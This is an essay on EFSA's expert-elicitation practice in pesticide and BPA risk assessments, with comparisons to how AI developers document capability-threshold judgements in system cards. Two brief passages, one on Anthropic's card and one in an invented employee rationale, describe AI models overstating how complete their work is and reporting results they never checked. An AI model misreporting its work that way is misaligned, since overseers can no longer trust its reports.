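If someone's food contains one pesticide at a margin of 300 and another at 150, the combined margin is 100, because 1/300 + 1/150 = 1/100. Each pesticide looks safer than that by itself. The formula assumes that the doses add up, so that neither pesticide strengthens or weakens the other's effect.

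In September 2018, the EU's member states agreed to consider taking action if the combined margin was below 100 for a person whose exposure is higher than that of 99.9% of the population (the 99.9th percentile). The 100 comes from the safety margin for single pesticides, which allows for people being 10 times as sensitive as the animals in the studies, and for some people being 10 times as sensitive as others. The member states, not EFSA's scientists, chose this number and added the condition that a margin of 100 would be "acceptable provided that the assumptions are sufficiently conservative".

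### What the model left out

EFSA's model combined official 2014–2016 residue tests on 30 plant foods with food diaries from ten groups: adults in four countries, children in three and toddlers in three. For each person and pesticide, it multiplied the amount of each food eaten by the average residue, then divided by body weight and by the harmless dose. These figures add up to 1/M. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, ran its own version and got nearly identical results.

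The model covered 128 pesticides that might cause hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid). At the 99.9th percentile, RIVM's version gave a margin of 266 for German adults, with a 95% interval of 228 to 302. For Dutch toddlers it gave 102, with an interval of 89 to 160. The Dutch survey had only 322 toddlers, so this estimate depends heavily on the one or two who took in the most.

These intervals mainly reflect chance variation in which people and foods the surveys included. They leave out most of the ways the model itself might be wrong. For example, when nobody had measured how much of a residue washing, peeling or cooking removes, the model included the full amount. It also included all 128 pesticides, although experts had estimated in an earlier elicitation that only about 71 of them cause hypothyroidism.

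### Judging each uncertainty separately

The working group checked every input and every part of the model for common problems such as missing data, biased samples and untested assumptions. It found 31 sources of uncertainty.

For each one, the experts imagined that someone had "fully resolved" it, for instance by obtaining perfect information. They then estimated the "multiplicative factor" by which this would change the median estimate of the margin for German adults. A factor above 1 means the model underestimates how safe people are. Each expert gave a range that they were at least 90% sure contained the true factor. They considered only German adults, who had the largest food survey, because repeating this for all ten groups would have taken ten times as long and exhausted the experts.

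| Source of uncertainty | Agreed range for the factor |
|---|---|
| Missing data on how processing changes residues | 1.2 to 5 |
| How often farmers use each authorised pesticide | 0.5 to 2 |
| Breakdown products that the model ignores | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Measurement error in laboratories | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Three exposure experts and two toxicology experts each answered alone within their own field, then settled their differences remotely. The exercise was crude, but it showed that missing data on processing mattered far more than laboratory error, so the group knew what to discuss.

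### From private answers to one correction

The experts next judged the sources together, again as a factor for German adults. They gave one combined factor for exposure and another for toxicology, because nobody in the group specialized in both.

Six experts answered privately, giving plausible limits, a median and quartiles, with written reasons. A seventh joined them for a three-day meeting, where an elicitor used the Sheffield method to lead them to a consensus. To keep them from sticking to their private medians, the elicitor switched to naming values and asking how likely the factor was to be above or below each.

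The experts defined "perfect information" only at this meeting. For exposure, it meant "actual consumption, occurrence, processing methods, processing factors etc." For toxicology, it meant a perfect set of animal studies, from which toxicologists would take the lowest cautious estimate of the dose that causes a 10% effect, together with perfect knowledge of which pesticides cause the harm and how they combine. These definitions give the question one true answer, but the experts had already made their private judgements, so some of their disagreement may have been about what the question meant. Anastassiadou and colleagues' experts agreed on their definition before anyone answered.

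For exposure, the group gave a 10% probability that the factor was below 1, 55% that it was above 1.5 and 25% that it was above 2. They expected processing to remove much of the residue. For toxicology, they gave a 40% probability that the factor was below 1. Bromide, the largest contributor to exposure, lacked some animal studies, which might have shown harm at lower doses.

The elicitor fitted a curve to each set of answers. The curves' medians are about 1.6 for exposure and 1.1 for toxicology, which together raise the German margin from 266 to roughly 460. To get the full distribution, a computer drew 100,000 pairs of factors from the two curves and multiplied each of the model's 100 estimates for a group by both factors in each pair.

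| Group | Model's margin (95% interval) | After the experts' correction | Calculated chance of a margin below 100 | Experts' final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 266 (228–302) | 459 (140–1,513) | 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Danish toddlers | 128 (110–172) | 225 (68–753) | 9.6% | 5–15% |
| Dutch toddlers | 102 (89–160) | 193 (57–676) | 15% | 10–15% |

The correction moved the best estimate for Danish toddlers further from the threshold of 100 but made it much more plausible that the toddlers had crossed it. The model's interval for them does not include 100, so someone who saw only the model's results would have concluded that they were safe. The experts thought the model was too cautious on average, but they were also much less sure of its results than its interval implied.

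An AI company could treat a test result in the same way. Suppose a laboratory trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 6 percentage points. The threshold is 10, so a company that looked only at the trial would report that the model was below it. Experts instead list reasons the 6 might be wrong, such as weak prompting, participants who gave up early, or tasks that were easier than the real ones. They then estimate the factor by which the result would change if they had perfect information. If their combined factor has a median of 1.2 and a 90% range of about 0.5 to 3 (invented figures), the chance that the true rise exceeds 10 points is about 28%, even before allowing for sampling error in the trial.

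### The last adjustment

The calculation had two obvious weaknesses. It applied the German correction to all ten groups, and it treated errors in exposure and errors in toxicology as unrelated. Better toxicology might show that a different pesticide mattered most, which would also change the experts' view of exposure.

For the last question, the experts therefore had to suppose that all the uncertainties, and the links between them, were resolved. For each group, they gave their probability that the margin would then be below 100, using ranges from EFSA's probability scale.

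The experts found the links hard to judge, so the analysts reran the calculation with different correlations. For Dutch toddlers, a correlation of 0.25 raised the probability from 15% to 18%, and a perfect correlation raised it to 23%. The experts thought 0.25 was the most they should allow for. They also expected processing to remove more residue from the diet of Dutch toddlers, who get much of their exposure from oranges, and settled on a probability of 10–15%. For German adults, a correlation of 0.25 gave a probability of 0.95%, so "under 1%" only just holds.

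The three days were not enough for this question. Afterwards one of the exposure experts drafted a set of ranges, and the others commented by email until everyone agreed. This procedure was weaker than the meeting because people reacting to a colleague's draft are likely to anchor on it.

The experts also assessed a second effect on the thyroid, changes to its C-cells that include tumours. The model's margins were all above 1,400, so the experts worked faster and skipped the private answers to the last question. They put the chance of a margin below 100 at under 1% for every group. The faster process was sensible because even a correction that cut the margins to a tenth would have left them above 100.

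### When the model put people over the line

The second assessment was harder. It covered 47 pesticides that block acetylcholinesterase and used residue tests from 2016 to 2018. The model gave margins below 100 for eight of the ten groups, and the lowest were about 52, for Italian adults and French children.

Much of this came from olive oil. Laboratories had tested 57 olive samples for the pesticides dimethoate and omethoate. One contained 4.9 mg/kg, and none of the others had more than 0.08. Without that one sample, the margin for Italian adults would have been 212. The model also assumed that all the residue on the olives ended up in the oil, because there were no reliable data on the effect of pressing.

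Twelve experts judged the separate uncertainties, this time for Italian adults, and eleven of them answered the later questions, meeting online. They agreed that resolving the exposure uncertainties would multiply the margin by between 1.5 and 10, most likely by 5 or 6. This correction moved the Italian estimate from well below the line to well above it:

| Group | Model's margin (95% interval) | After the experts' correction | Calculated chance of a margin below 100 | Experts' final judgement |
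|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian adults | 52 (17–266) | 321 (82–2,115) | 4.9% | 1–10% |
| French children | 52 (17–191) | 316 (82–1,608) | 5.0% | 10–50% |
| Dutch children | 91 (41–149) | 538 (187–1,273) | 0.09% | 10–33% |

A calculation limited how far EFSA's experts could explain away a bad result, as a sceptic might accuse them of doing. The analysts had rerun the model assuming that no residue at all survives processing, and the margin for Italian adults rose to 503, or 9.7 times the original. Processing data alone could therefore not justify a larger factor. An AI company that corrects a test result should likewise calculate the largest correction its explanation could support, because a company that disliked a score could have its staff judge that the test exaggerates.

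The same rerun showed a serious error in the calculation for the other groups. For Dutch children, removing all residues from processed food multiplied the margin by only 2.4, so a factor of 5 or 6 was too large for them. One of the exposure experts noticed the difference while the group was answering the last question privately. The analysts then recalculated the probabilities with smaller corrections, and the probability for Dutch children rose from 0.09% to a final range of 10–33%.

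AI developers run the same risk when they reuse an argument about one model for the next. For example, they may judge that a test overstates a model's abilities because the model saw similar tasks in training. That judgement may not hold for the model's successor, so someone has to reassess it for each model.

The toxicologists could not agree on a curve in their online meeting, and three rounds of emails followed. The elicitor, who is supposed to give no judgement on the subject, drew a curve roughly midway between the competing ones, and the experts accepted it. That is closer to a compromise than to the reasoned consensus the Sheffield method calls for. The choice of curve made little difference here, because a rival curve raised the probability for Italian adults only from 4.9% to 5.5%.

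The group left one uncertainty out of its numbers, which is whether other kinds of pesticide also reduce the enzyme's activity by putting cells under chemical stress. In one study, enzyme activity was 35% lower in greenhouse workers who used such pesticides than in a comparison group. Standard animal studies rarely measure this effect, so the experts could not estimate it, and the assessment's summary mentions the omission. The probabilities in the table are therefore based on the assumption that the effect does not matter.

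### How much certainty is enough

EFSA reports its certainty about the more likely answer. For the thyroid, it expressed the 10–15% probability that the margin for Dutch toddlers was below 100 as "85–90% certainty (likely)" that it was at least 100. For German adults, it reported "> 99% certainty (almost certain)". For acetylcholinesterase, the certainty for French children was 50–90%.

The second assessment nevertheless concluded overall that, "with varying degrees of certainty, cumulative exposure does not exceed the threshold" for any group. This is a poor summary because it covers both a group for which the experts were at least 90% sure and another for which the evidence might support no better than even odds. Someone who reads only that conclusion will probably think that EFSA cleared every group.

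The wording also comes close to making a decision that belongs to the risk managers, who here are the Commission and the member states. They set the line at 100, but their condition that the assumptions be "sufficiently conservative" contains no percentage. How much the missing percentage matters becomes clear when one applies several possible requirements to EFSA's results:

| Required certainty | Thyroid (hypothyroidism) | Acetylcholinesterase |
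|---|---|---|
| 80% | All ten groups pass | Four pass, six unclear |
| 90% | Eight pass, one unclear, one fails | Two pass, two unclear, six fail |
| 95% | Six pass, four fail | Two unclear, eight fail |

"Unclear" means the experts' range includes values on both sides of the requirement. If the managers had asked for 80% in advance, the second group of experts would have known that 50–90% was too wide to be useful, and could have spent more time on the estimate for French children.

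A safety framework has the same gap if it defines a capability threshold but not how sure the company must be that a model is below it. The people who judge the model then have to choose the level of certainty themselves, usually without saying so.

### Later assessments

EFSA has since repeated and extended this work. According to its web page *Chemical mixtures*, a 2021 comparison found no significant change in exposure to the thyroid pesticides between 2014–2016 and 2016–2018. EFSA took this as a sign that repeating such assessments every three years is enough.

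In 2022 EFSA assessed pesticides that might cause malformations of the head in unborn children, and again concluded with varying certainty that exposure was below the threshold for action. *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (Mohimont, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) also compares the results with a stricter margin of 500. For skeletal malformations, it was "about as likely as not" that the margin exceeded 500 in most groups. Judging the same evidence against two thresholds takes little extra work, and it keeps an assessment useful if the managers later change the threshold. This would suit AI companies, whose thresholds change more often than EFSA's.

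A full assessment takes a lot of work, so EFSA has looked for ways to do fewer of them. In 2024 it screened 350 substances and 16 organs and concluded that 70% of the organs needed no further assessment. It is now working on the liver, the kidneys and reproduction, and aims to finish all necessary assessments by 2030. *Update of the 2024 standard regulatory actions* (Van Donkersgoed, Schepens and colleagues, 2025) describes standard model runs both for residues that people have already eaten and for pesticide uses that companies are still applying for.

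EFSA is also redoing the hypothyroidism assessment with data from 2020 to 2022. In September 2025 its experts started planning the new uncertainty analysis, with separate meetings for toxicology and exposure.

### What a reader can check

Someone who doubts the 2020 result can look up the names of the seven experts, the questions they answered, the agreed range for each of the 31 uncertainties, the probabilities behind each correction and the formulas of the fitted curves. This is enough detail to find mistakes, such as one in the curve for the exposure factor. The experts agreed that the factor had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 3, but the published curve gives about 3%. The error is in the reassuring direction, but it hardly affects the chance of a margin below 100, which depends on the other end of the curve.

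The report also shows that the roles overlapped. All seven experts are among its ten authors, and the elicitor belonged to the same working group. The experts were therefore judging the uncertainty of their own assessment. EFSA's manual recommends more separation between roles, and an AI company with the same arrangement would deserve the same criticism.

Other details are harder to find. The results chapter of the thyroid assessment shows the experts' agreed curves but not their private ones, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed before the meeting. The second assessment includes records of its elicitations in the appendices, but the study authors' names are blacked out in its list of the animal studies behind each harmless dose. The minutes EFSA (2025) published for the new thyroid analysis list the attendees and confirm that EFSA checked their interests, but cover the scientific discussion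 in one sentence.

Nobody can check whether the probabilities were right, because perfect information about what Dutch toddlers ate in 2015 will never exist. Neither group of experts answered seed questions, so there is no record of how well calibrated they were. Another seven experts might have said 5% or 30% for those toddlers, and we would have to repeat the elicitation with a new group to find out.

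## Recording the process and the reasons

EFSA's manual has the organisers of an elicitation write three documents, each for different readers. The first records exactly what the organisers did, so that others can repeat the elicitation with new experts. The second is a much shorter account for the risk assessors who use the result. The third is for the experts, who may want to see what happened to their own answers.

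### Three documents

The elicitor usually writes the result report, which EFSA publishes alongside the risk assessment. The report covers the question, the experts, the method and the answer, and it has to make sense on its own. It must specify which result the assessors should use. In the workshop on the new bacterium, that would be the second of the two fitted curves.

The technical support document is for people who want to check the work. The Working Group, the Steering Group and the Elicitation Group each write about their own decisions.

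Feedback to experts is confidential. Experts who ask for it get a summary of their own answers and enough of the analysis to see how those answers affected the result. If the analysis shows that someone was overconfident, the elicitor tells them. The simplest form of feedback is to tell each expert their code in the published data, such as "Expert 3", so they can check that their numbers are right.

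### From the decision to the final answers

The technical support document covers three milestones, starting with the decision to ask experts. The Working Group describes its risk model, how it will use the answer, and how much time and staff EFSA has set aside. It also lists the search terms and sources it used to look for data. An outsider can then repeat the search and check whether the group needed experts or had missed a study.

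The next milestone is the plan for the elicitation, including the choice of experts. The Steering Group records how its question differs from the original problem and which other wordings it considered. It also compares the final panel with the criteria it set beforehand and discusses how any gap could affect the result.

The Steering Group also describes whom it contacted and how they responded, because refusals can bias a panel. If it invites four academics and four people from industry, and three of the industry people decline, a reader who sees only the final list of four academics and one person from industry will probably think the Group preferred academics.

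The last milestone is the elicitation. The Elicitation Group keeps its training material, invitation letters, attendance lists and any clarifications it gave. It records the answers from every stage, notes where it departed from the plan, and reports whether the experts approved the result or some disagreed.

Some of this also goes into the result report, because it affects how assessors should use the number. If the experts changed the question, for instance to exclude certain conditions, the elicitor must explain the change. The report includes the question in every language the organisers used. This would have mattered in the WHO's study of foodborne disease, which used five languages. The report also includes any participant's complaint about the result.

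EFSA's *Transparency in Risk Assessment* (2009) also requires assessors doing urgent work to explain how the lack of time affected the uncertainty of their answer, and how long it would take to reduce that uncertainty. An AI company that judges a model shortly before release could easily do the same.

### Enough detail to run it again

According to EFSA, the technical support document should contain enough detail for a reader to repeat the whole exercise, at least in principle, with other experts. New experts would probably give somewhat different numbers. The difference would show how much the answer depends on the choice of experts, and would not mean the first group had made a mistake.

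If the record includes each expert's answers, readers can also test a result without questioning anyone. For example, the experts differed on the chance that the food with the new bacterium arrives with more than 2,000 bacteria per gram. Expert 2 put it at 25%, and lognormal curves fitted to the other experts' answers give roughly 1%, 10% and 22% for Experts 1, 3 and 4. The average is just under 15%, but it rises to 19% without Expert 1 and falls to 11% without Expert 2. If the risk managers had decided to act at 15%, they would want to know that leaving out Expert 1 would change the decision.

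A threshold judgement about an AI model would be harder to repeat. New experts would need access to the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced within months, and they could not recreate the experience of staff who had used it every day. But a company can still record the question, the criteria for selecting experts and the answers, and outsiders could ask other people the same question about the next model.

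### Reasons and guesses

A number without a reason is hard to check because a reader can't tell whether the expert relied on a large study or a vague memory. EFSA wants a written rationale for each answer when the panel or the questionnaire is small. With many experts or questions, the organisers may ask for reasons for only some answers. Every questionnaire should end with a space for comments on anything the organisers forgot. The organisers may edit the replies slightly for the final report, but must show the experts the changes.

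EFSA's invented Delphi exercise on the new bacterium shows how little this can produce:

| | Upper limit | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5,000: "I have checked our logs and found this extreme value" | 200: lower than the typical value they had just given | 400: "Idem" |
| Expert 2 | 3,000: "Commonly found" | 350: "I guess" | 2,000: "From dataset" |
| Expert 3 | 1,000: no reason | 100: no reason | 500: no reason |
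| Expert 4 | 5,000: "Often high values are observed" | 500: "I think this is the average" | 1,500: the average high amount they come across |

Even these replies are useful to an elicitor who reads them closely. Expert 2 describes an upper limit of 3,000 as "commonly found", and so has probably misunderstood the question. Expert 4 has averaged the high readings, which does not give an upper quartile. Expert 2 mentions a dataset and Expert 1 mentions logs, but neither gives any details. Expert 4 also refers to an email about transport data that is not part of the exercise.

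In the second round, the organisers send the experts only the reasons for the medians and quartiles, because they do not ask about the limits again. The other three experts therefore never learn that Expert 1 found a level of 5,000 in real logs. EFSA admits that the reasoning in its example is limited.

A useful reason includes the expert's evidence and what would change their mind. In an invented example, an employee who gives a 20% probability that a model could replace a junior researcher writes: "Last month I gave it 30 tasks that I would normally give a new colleague. It finished 21 without help. In five of the others, it reported results it had never checked. If that stopped, I would go above 50%." Another employee could object that the 30 tasks were unusually easy.

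### Names without answers

EFSA publishes the experts' names and affiliations but does not attribute individual answers to them. In the data, each expert has only a neutral label. The organisers also leave out an expert's background if only one or a few panel members have it.

EFSA's main reason for not linking estimates to named experts is to encourage candour. Experts whose estimates are public may have to defend them to a company or a government department. To avoid this, they might change their estimates or refuse to take part. EFSA bases this argument on other organisations' guidelines rather than on experiments, but it is plausible. It is even stronger for an AI company's employees, because the company that reads their answers also pays them. For sensitive cases, EFSA recommends that outside contractors run the elicitation under a duty of confidentiality. An AI company could also have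 an outsider collect the answers and keep the list that links names to labels, so that managers never see it.

The main argument against anonymity is that it hides how experts' interests affect their estimates. If a panel of eight includes three people from industry and three of its estimates are very low, readers will want to know whether the industry experts gave them. Anonymous experts also risk nothing by being careless, and outsiders cannot see whether someone who did badly on one panel is now serving on another.

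Anonymity is often weak. The invented Delphi panel consists of a logistics scheduler, a public health professor, a border inspector and a food company's inspector. Someone who knows the panellists could probably guess who wrote "our logs". Removing such clues would protect the experts better but would also remove the best evidence in the record.

A company could reduce the problem by publishing answers by group, as long as each group has several members. If five employees and five outsiders took part, readers could compare the two groups' estimates without learning who gave which. This would address the most important conflict of interest in a threshold judgement and still protect individuals reasonably well.

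### What AI developers record

AI developers publish a lot about their models. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). But much less of this material explains how people reached their judgements. The table compares EFSA's requirements with Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's July card for the GPT-5.6 models. Both companies have since published newer cards, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several for the GPT-6 generation.

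| EFSA's item | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why experts were necessary | Models beat the best human scores on many older R&D tests | No reason for using an expert survey to set pass marks | OpenAI's reason |
| Final question | Full threshold, but no question to staff | Full threshold, but no question to the surveyed experts | The questions and any changes to them |
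| Choice of experts | Fields of the specialists who rated weapons risk | "20 independent experts" | Criteria, invitations and refusals |
| Training | Rating scale with a description of each grade | None described for the survey | Instructions and practice questions |
| Individual answers | One dot per specialist, but nothing for staff | None from the survey | Answers from staff and surveyed experts |
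| Reasons | General list of the model's weaknesses | The company's own reasoning | Reasons linked to individual answers |
| Departures from plan | Specialists generally used an earlier version of the model | One cybersecurity test used 34 of its 40 tasks | How far these could change the conclusion |
| Disagreement | One specialist's very low score | None reported from the survey | Whether any staff objected |
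| Result | "Not close" to replacing researchers | Below Critical in cybersecurity | A probability |

Anthropic's weapons ratings come closest to EFSA's practice. The card includes the rating scale and shows every specialist's score as an unlabelled dot, so readers can see the spread. Two of the chemistry specialists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. This is nearly the largest disagreement the scale allows. Anthropic reports that the third specialist found the model a very weak assistant but does not explain why. The specialist might have asked harder questions, prompted the model badly or noticed errors that the others missed, and each of these would justify a different conclusion.

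The card contains much less about automated R&D. The most significant factor was again that staff had used the model heavily and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic does not report how many people it consulted or what it asked them. In April it described three of Mythos Preview's failures, but the September card has only a general description of a model that often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. The reasons are harder to check than they were in April, although Anthropic considers the weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models.

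OpenAI used a survey of 20 experts to help set the pass marks for two biology tests. In one, the model has to pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target. Guessing at random would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the mark at 30%. It explained that errors multiply over many steps, so a model probably needs a fairly high success rate at each step to make a real difference. That reasoning seems to call for a higher mark, because three such steps in a row at 30% would succeed only 2.7% of the time. But a low mark is the cautious choice, and researchers can often repeat a failed step, so 30% may well be sensible. With the experts' answers, readers could tell whether most of them chose something close to 30% or whether OpenAI settled on it after getting answers from 25% to 80%.

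Both companies are more open about a virology test on which 36 specialists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its mark for notable ability. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the score that only one specialist in five would beat. Because both explain their rule, readers can compare the marks and see that the difference doesn't matter here. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, which are above both marks.

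OpenAI also explains in some detail why it ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol spent days looking for flaws in well-protected software and found promising leads, but it never built a complete working attack. OpenAI says the model was bad at judging which leads to pursue. The decision to rule out Critical relied mostly on a test, so a record of expert opinions would add less to it than to Anthropic's finding on R&D.

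Anthropic and OpenAI both keep public logs of corrections. Two days after publishing its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on one test, along with some mislabelled charts. OpenAI's (2026) card for GPT-6 Astra lists dated changes, including updates to some of its alignment tests. A similar log could show when a company changed its mind about a threshold and why.

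### What secrecy can justify

EFSA keeps some information confidential too, but its 2009 guidance calls for disclosing as much as possible and withholding only an "essential minimum", mainly companies' industrial property. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives two grounds for removing text, that it could help someone misuse AI and that it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the benefit to the public does not justify. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, but it asks the internal and external reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

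The danger of misuse clearly justifies leaving out the attack scenarios that the biology and chemistry specialists developed. It may also justify withholding their names, because people who know how to make biological or chemical weapons could become targets. But Anthropic could still publish how it found the specialists, how many declined to take part, and whether any had worked for the company before.

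Anthropic can reasonably withhold some measures of its research speed, since competitors would learn a lot from them, but this does not justify withholding the judgement that people drew from those measures. Experts who had seen the secret data could each give a probability that progress had doubled because of AI, and the company could publish only the probabilities. Readers could not check the data, but they would know how sure the experts were and how much they disagreed.

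Companies should also say what they have removed. In the April update, Anthropic marked several cuts with a note saying it made them to protect intellectual property, which at least tells readers where the gaps are and why. The contents list of its February risk report includes an appendix whose title is also missing, so readers can't tell even its subject from the list. Outside reviewers can fill some of these gaps. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had access to five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

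Neither ground justifies most of the gaps in the table. An attacker would gain nothing, and a competitor very little, from learning how many employees a company asked, how it chose them, whether they answered before or after talking to their managers, or how many disagreed. The wording of a question might occasionally reveal a secret project, but the company could remove that part and mark the cut.

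Companies may have another reason for silence. If a company publishes that its own experts saw a 20% chance that a model had crossed a threshold, and the model later causes harm, lawyers and journalists will quote the number. That hurts the company, but the fact that others can quote the number is also much of the reason such a record is useful to them.

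## Review, dissent and challenge from outside

A full record lets outsiders find mistakes, but someone must also be able to object and get an answer. At EFSA, several groups can object to a judgement, some before publication and some after.

### Objections inside the agency and from the public

Each stage of an elicitation is reviewed, and the finished assessment then goes to one of EFSA's scientific panels. Under EFSA's founding law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), a panel has up to 21 members and acts by majority, and "minority opinions shall be recorded".

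In 2010, for example, an EFSA panel reviewed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and kept the existing limit on daily intake. One member argued in a minority opinion that the limit should become temporary, because some studies had raised doubts about the effects of low doses. EFSA made the limit temporary in 2015, for much the same reason. The 2010 opinion included the dissent, so its readers knew about the doubt five years before EFSA acted on it.

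EFSA also publishes drafts for comment. In the *Public Consultation on the Draft Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2013), it promised to publish every comment, naming organisations but not private individuals. It would not consider comments on policy or risk management. This keeps the discussion on the science, but people who think the regulators accept too much risk must raise that with the Commission.

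Critics can only challenge evidence they know about. Companies that want EFSA to assess a product must therefore register the studies they commission for it, with the planned start and completion dates. If a company registers a study and then leaves it out of its application without a good reason, the application is invalid. The company can apply again with the missing study, but EFSA waits six months before starting the assessment.

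AI developers could register their dangerous-capability tests with an outside body in the same way. Readers of a system card would then know whether the developer had left out a test because it disliked the result. Developers run far more tests than pesticide companies do, so they would probably have to register only the ones they plan to use in a threshold judgement.

### When two agencies disagree

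Article 30 of the same regulation covers conflicts between EFSA and other bodies that do similar work. EFSA has to look out for such conflicts, share its information with the other body and try to resolve the difference. If the two bodies can't resolve it, they must publish a joint report on their disagreement.

EFSA's *Advisory Forum Recommended Good Practice* sets out how to handle a dispute with a national agency. Experts from both sides exchange documents, if possible two weeks before they meet, and each side provides one chair for the meeting. Both agencies publish the resulting document on their websites, and EFSA keeps a list of all such disputes.

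The EU strengthened Article 30 through *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) because conflicting opinions had created uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. A joint report must now give the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. If the dispute is about whether a substance meets the EU's criteria for a hazard, such as causing cancer, the Commission can ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to propose an official classification. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can also have EFSA order new studies to check the evidence.

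A joint report would have been useful in November, when METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic seemed to conflict with the company's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its R&D threshold. Readers had to work out for themselves whether METR and Anthropic disagreed about the facts or were measuring different things.

### Outside advisers and appeals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies more on outside advisers, who were part of the reason it began using expert elicitation. According to EPA (2004), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended formal elicitation where data on the uncertainty of air pollution's effects were lacking. EPA's 2006 study of fine particles grew out of that work.

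EPA later set up a task force on expert elicitation and sent a draft of the task force's report to the Science Advisory Board, a body of outside scientists created by Congress. Swackhamer and Hammitt signed the board's *Review of EPA's Draft expert elicitation task force white paper*. The final version, EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), contains only the task force's opinions and does not require anyone to follow a particular procedure.

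The terms on which outside advisers are appointed also limit how independent they can be. In January 2025, EPA's new leadership dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board.

ECHA has two committees that give opinions on proposals to restrict a chemical. The Committee for Risk Assessment considers the risks, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis considers the costs and benefits. If a committee cannot reach a consensus, ECHA must publish the minority's position and the reasons for it. This duty is more explicit than EFSA's duty to record minority positions.

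Companies can also challenge some of ECHA's decisions before its Board of Appeal, for instance an order to run more animal tests. The board's members work for ECHA but take no instructions from it and can have no other duties there. An appeal suspends the decision, and the board can replace it with its own or send the case back. Companies cannot appeal to the board against a committee's opinion on a restriction, because the Commission decides on restrictions and companies have to challenge its decision in court.

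This arrangement would only partly suit AI threshold judgements. A chemical company appeals because a decision costs it money. An AI developer that decides its own model is below a threshold has no reason to appeal, and the people who might be harmed have no right to appeal. An AI appeals board would have to accept cases from outsiders or from dissenting employees.

### A limit 20,000 times lower

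BPA can pass from packaging into food in small amounts. EFSA's tolerable daily intake for BPA is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable harm. In 2023, EFSA lowered it from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times less.

Other agencies had challenged EFSA on BPA before. In 2011, EFSA compared its conclusions with those of the French food safety agency and kept its limit. In 2016, the Dutch authorities asked it to reconsider because of possible effects on the immune system. EFSA found the studies too weak but promised to include them in its next full review. In that review, it based the new limit on an immune effect.

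*Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) started from a study in which young mice whose mothers had consumed BPA had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation. Allowing for the differences between mice and people, the panel calculated a starting dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram per day. It divided this by 2.5 because people may be more sensitive than mice, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 2 because of uncertainty in the assessment. This gave 0.16, which the panel rounded to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram per day.

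EFSA had estimated in 2015 that adults take in very roughly 100 to 400 nanograms per kilogram per day. The table compares that estimate with each limit, including one from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR):

| Source of the limit | Limit (nanograms per kg per day) | Adult intake as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2006 | 50,000 | 0.002–0.008 |
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 | 0.025–0.1 |
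| EFSA, 2021 draft | 0.04 | 2,500–10,000 |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 | 500–2,000 |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 | 0.5–2 |

The intake estimate uses old data, and actual intake has probably fallen since then. But it would have to fall at least 500-fold to meet EFSA's new limit, so EFSA concluded that BPA in food was a health concern for all age groups.

### What expert judgement added

The final factor of 2 came from expert judgement. Effects other than the one on Th17 cells might occur at lower doses, and some studies were not suitable for calculating a dose. The panel's experts therefore estimated the probability that the lowest dose causing a harmful effect relevant to people was below 8.2 nanograms. Their average estimate was 57–73%. Individual answers covered a wider range, and the experts differed substantially over the two groups of immune effects that mattered most at low doses.

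The panel considered a probability of 57–73% high enough to justify an extra safety factor. It chose a factor of 2 so that the lowest harmful dose would be equally likely to lie above or below the adjusted starting point of about 4 nanograms. EFSA published this reasoning, so readers can ask why the panel settled for even odds, when 95% certainty would have required a larger factor. The scientists decided how much certainty to require, although that is a decision for risk managers.

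In the 2021 draft, the starting dose was 0.93 nanograms. The panel put the chance that no other effect was more sensitive at about 90% and added no extra factor. These figures do not necessarily contradict the later ones, because another effect is more likely to occur below 8.2 nanograms than below 0.93. But the final limit was five times as high as the draft limit, so the panel had not treated its first answer as settled.

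Expert judgement contributed very little to the 20,000-fold reduction. Without the extra factor, the limit would have been 0.3 instead of 0.2. Nearly all of the reduction came from earlier decisions about which effects count as harmful and how to convert a mouse dose into a human dose. The other agencies objected mainly to those decisions.

### Why BfR and EMA objected

BfR rejected the choice of Th17 cells because the mice in the study had shown no sign of illness. Nobody had found the effect in any other species. In a large US study, researchers gave rats up to 125 million times EFSA's new limit, checked for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found nothing harmful. When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) made the same point, EFSA replied that the US researchers had not measured Th17 cells in mice. That is true, but it does not explain why the rats stayed healthy.

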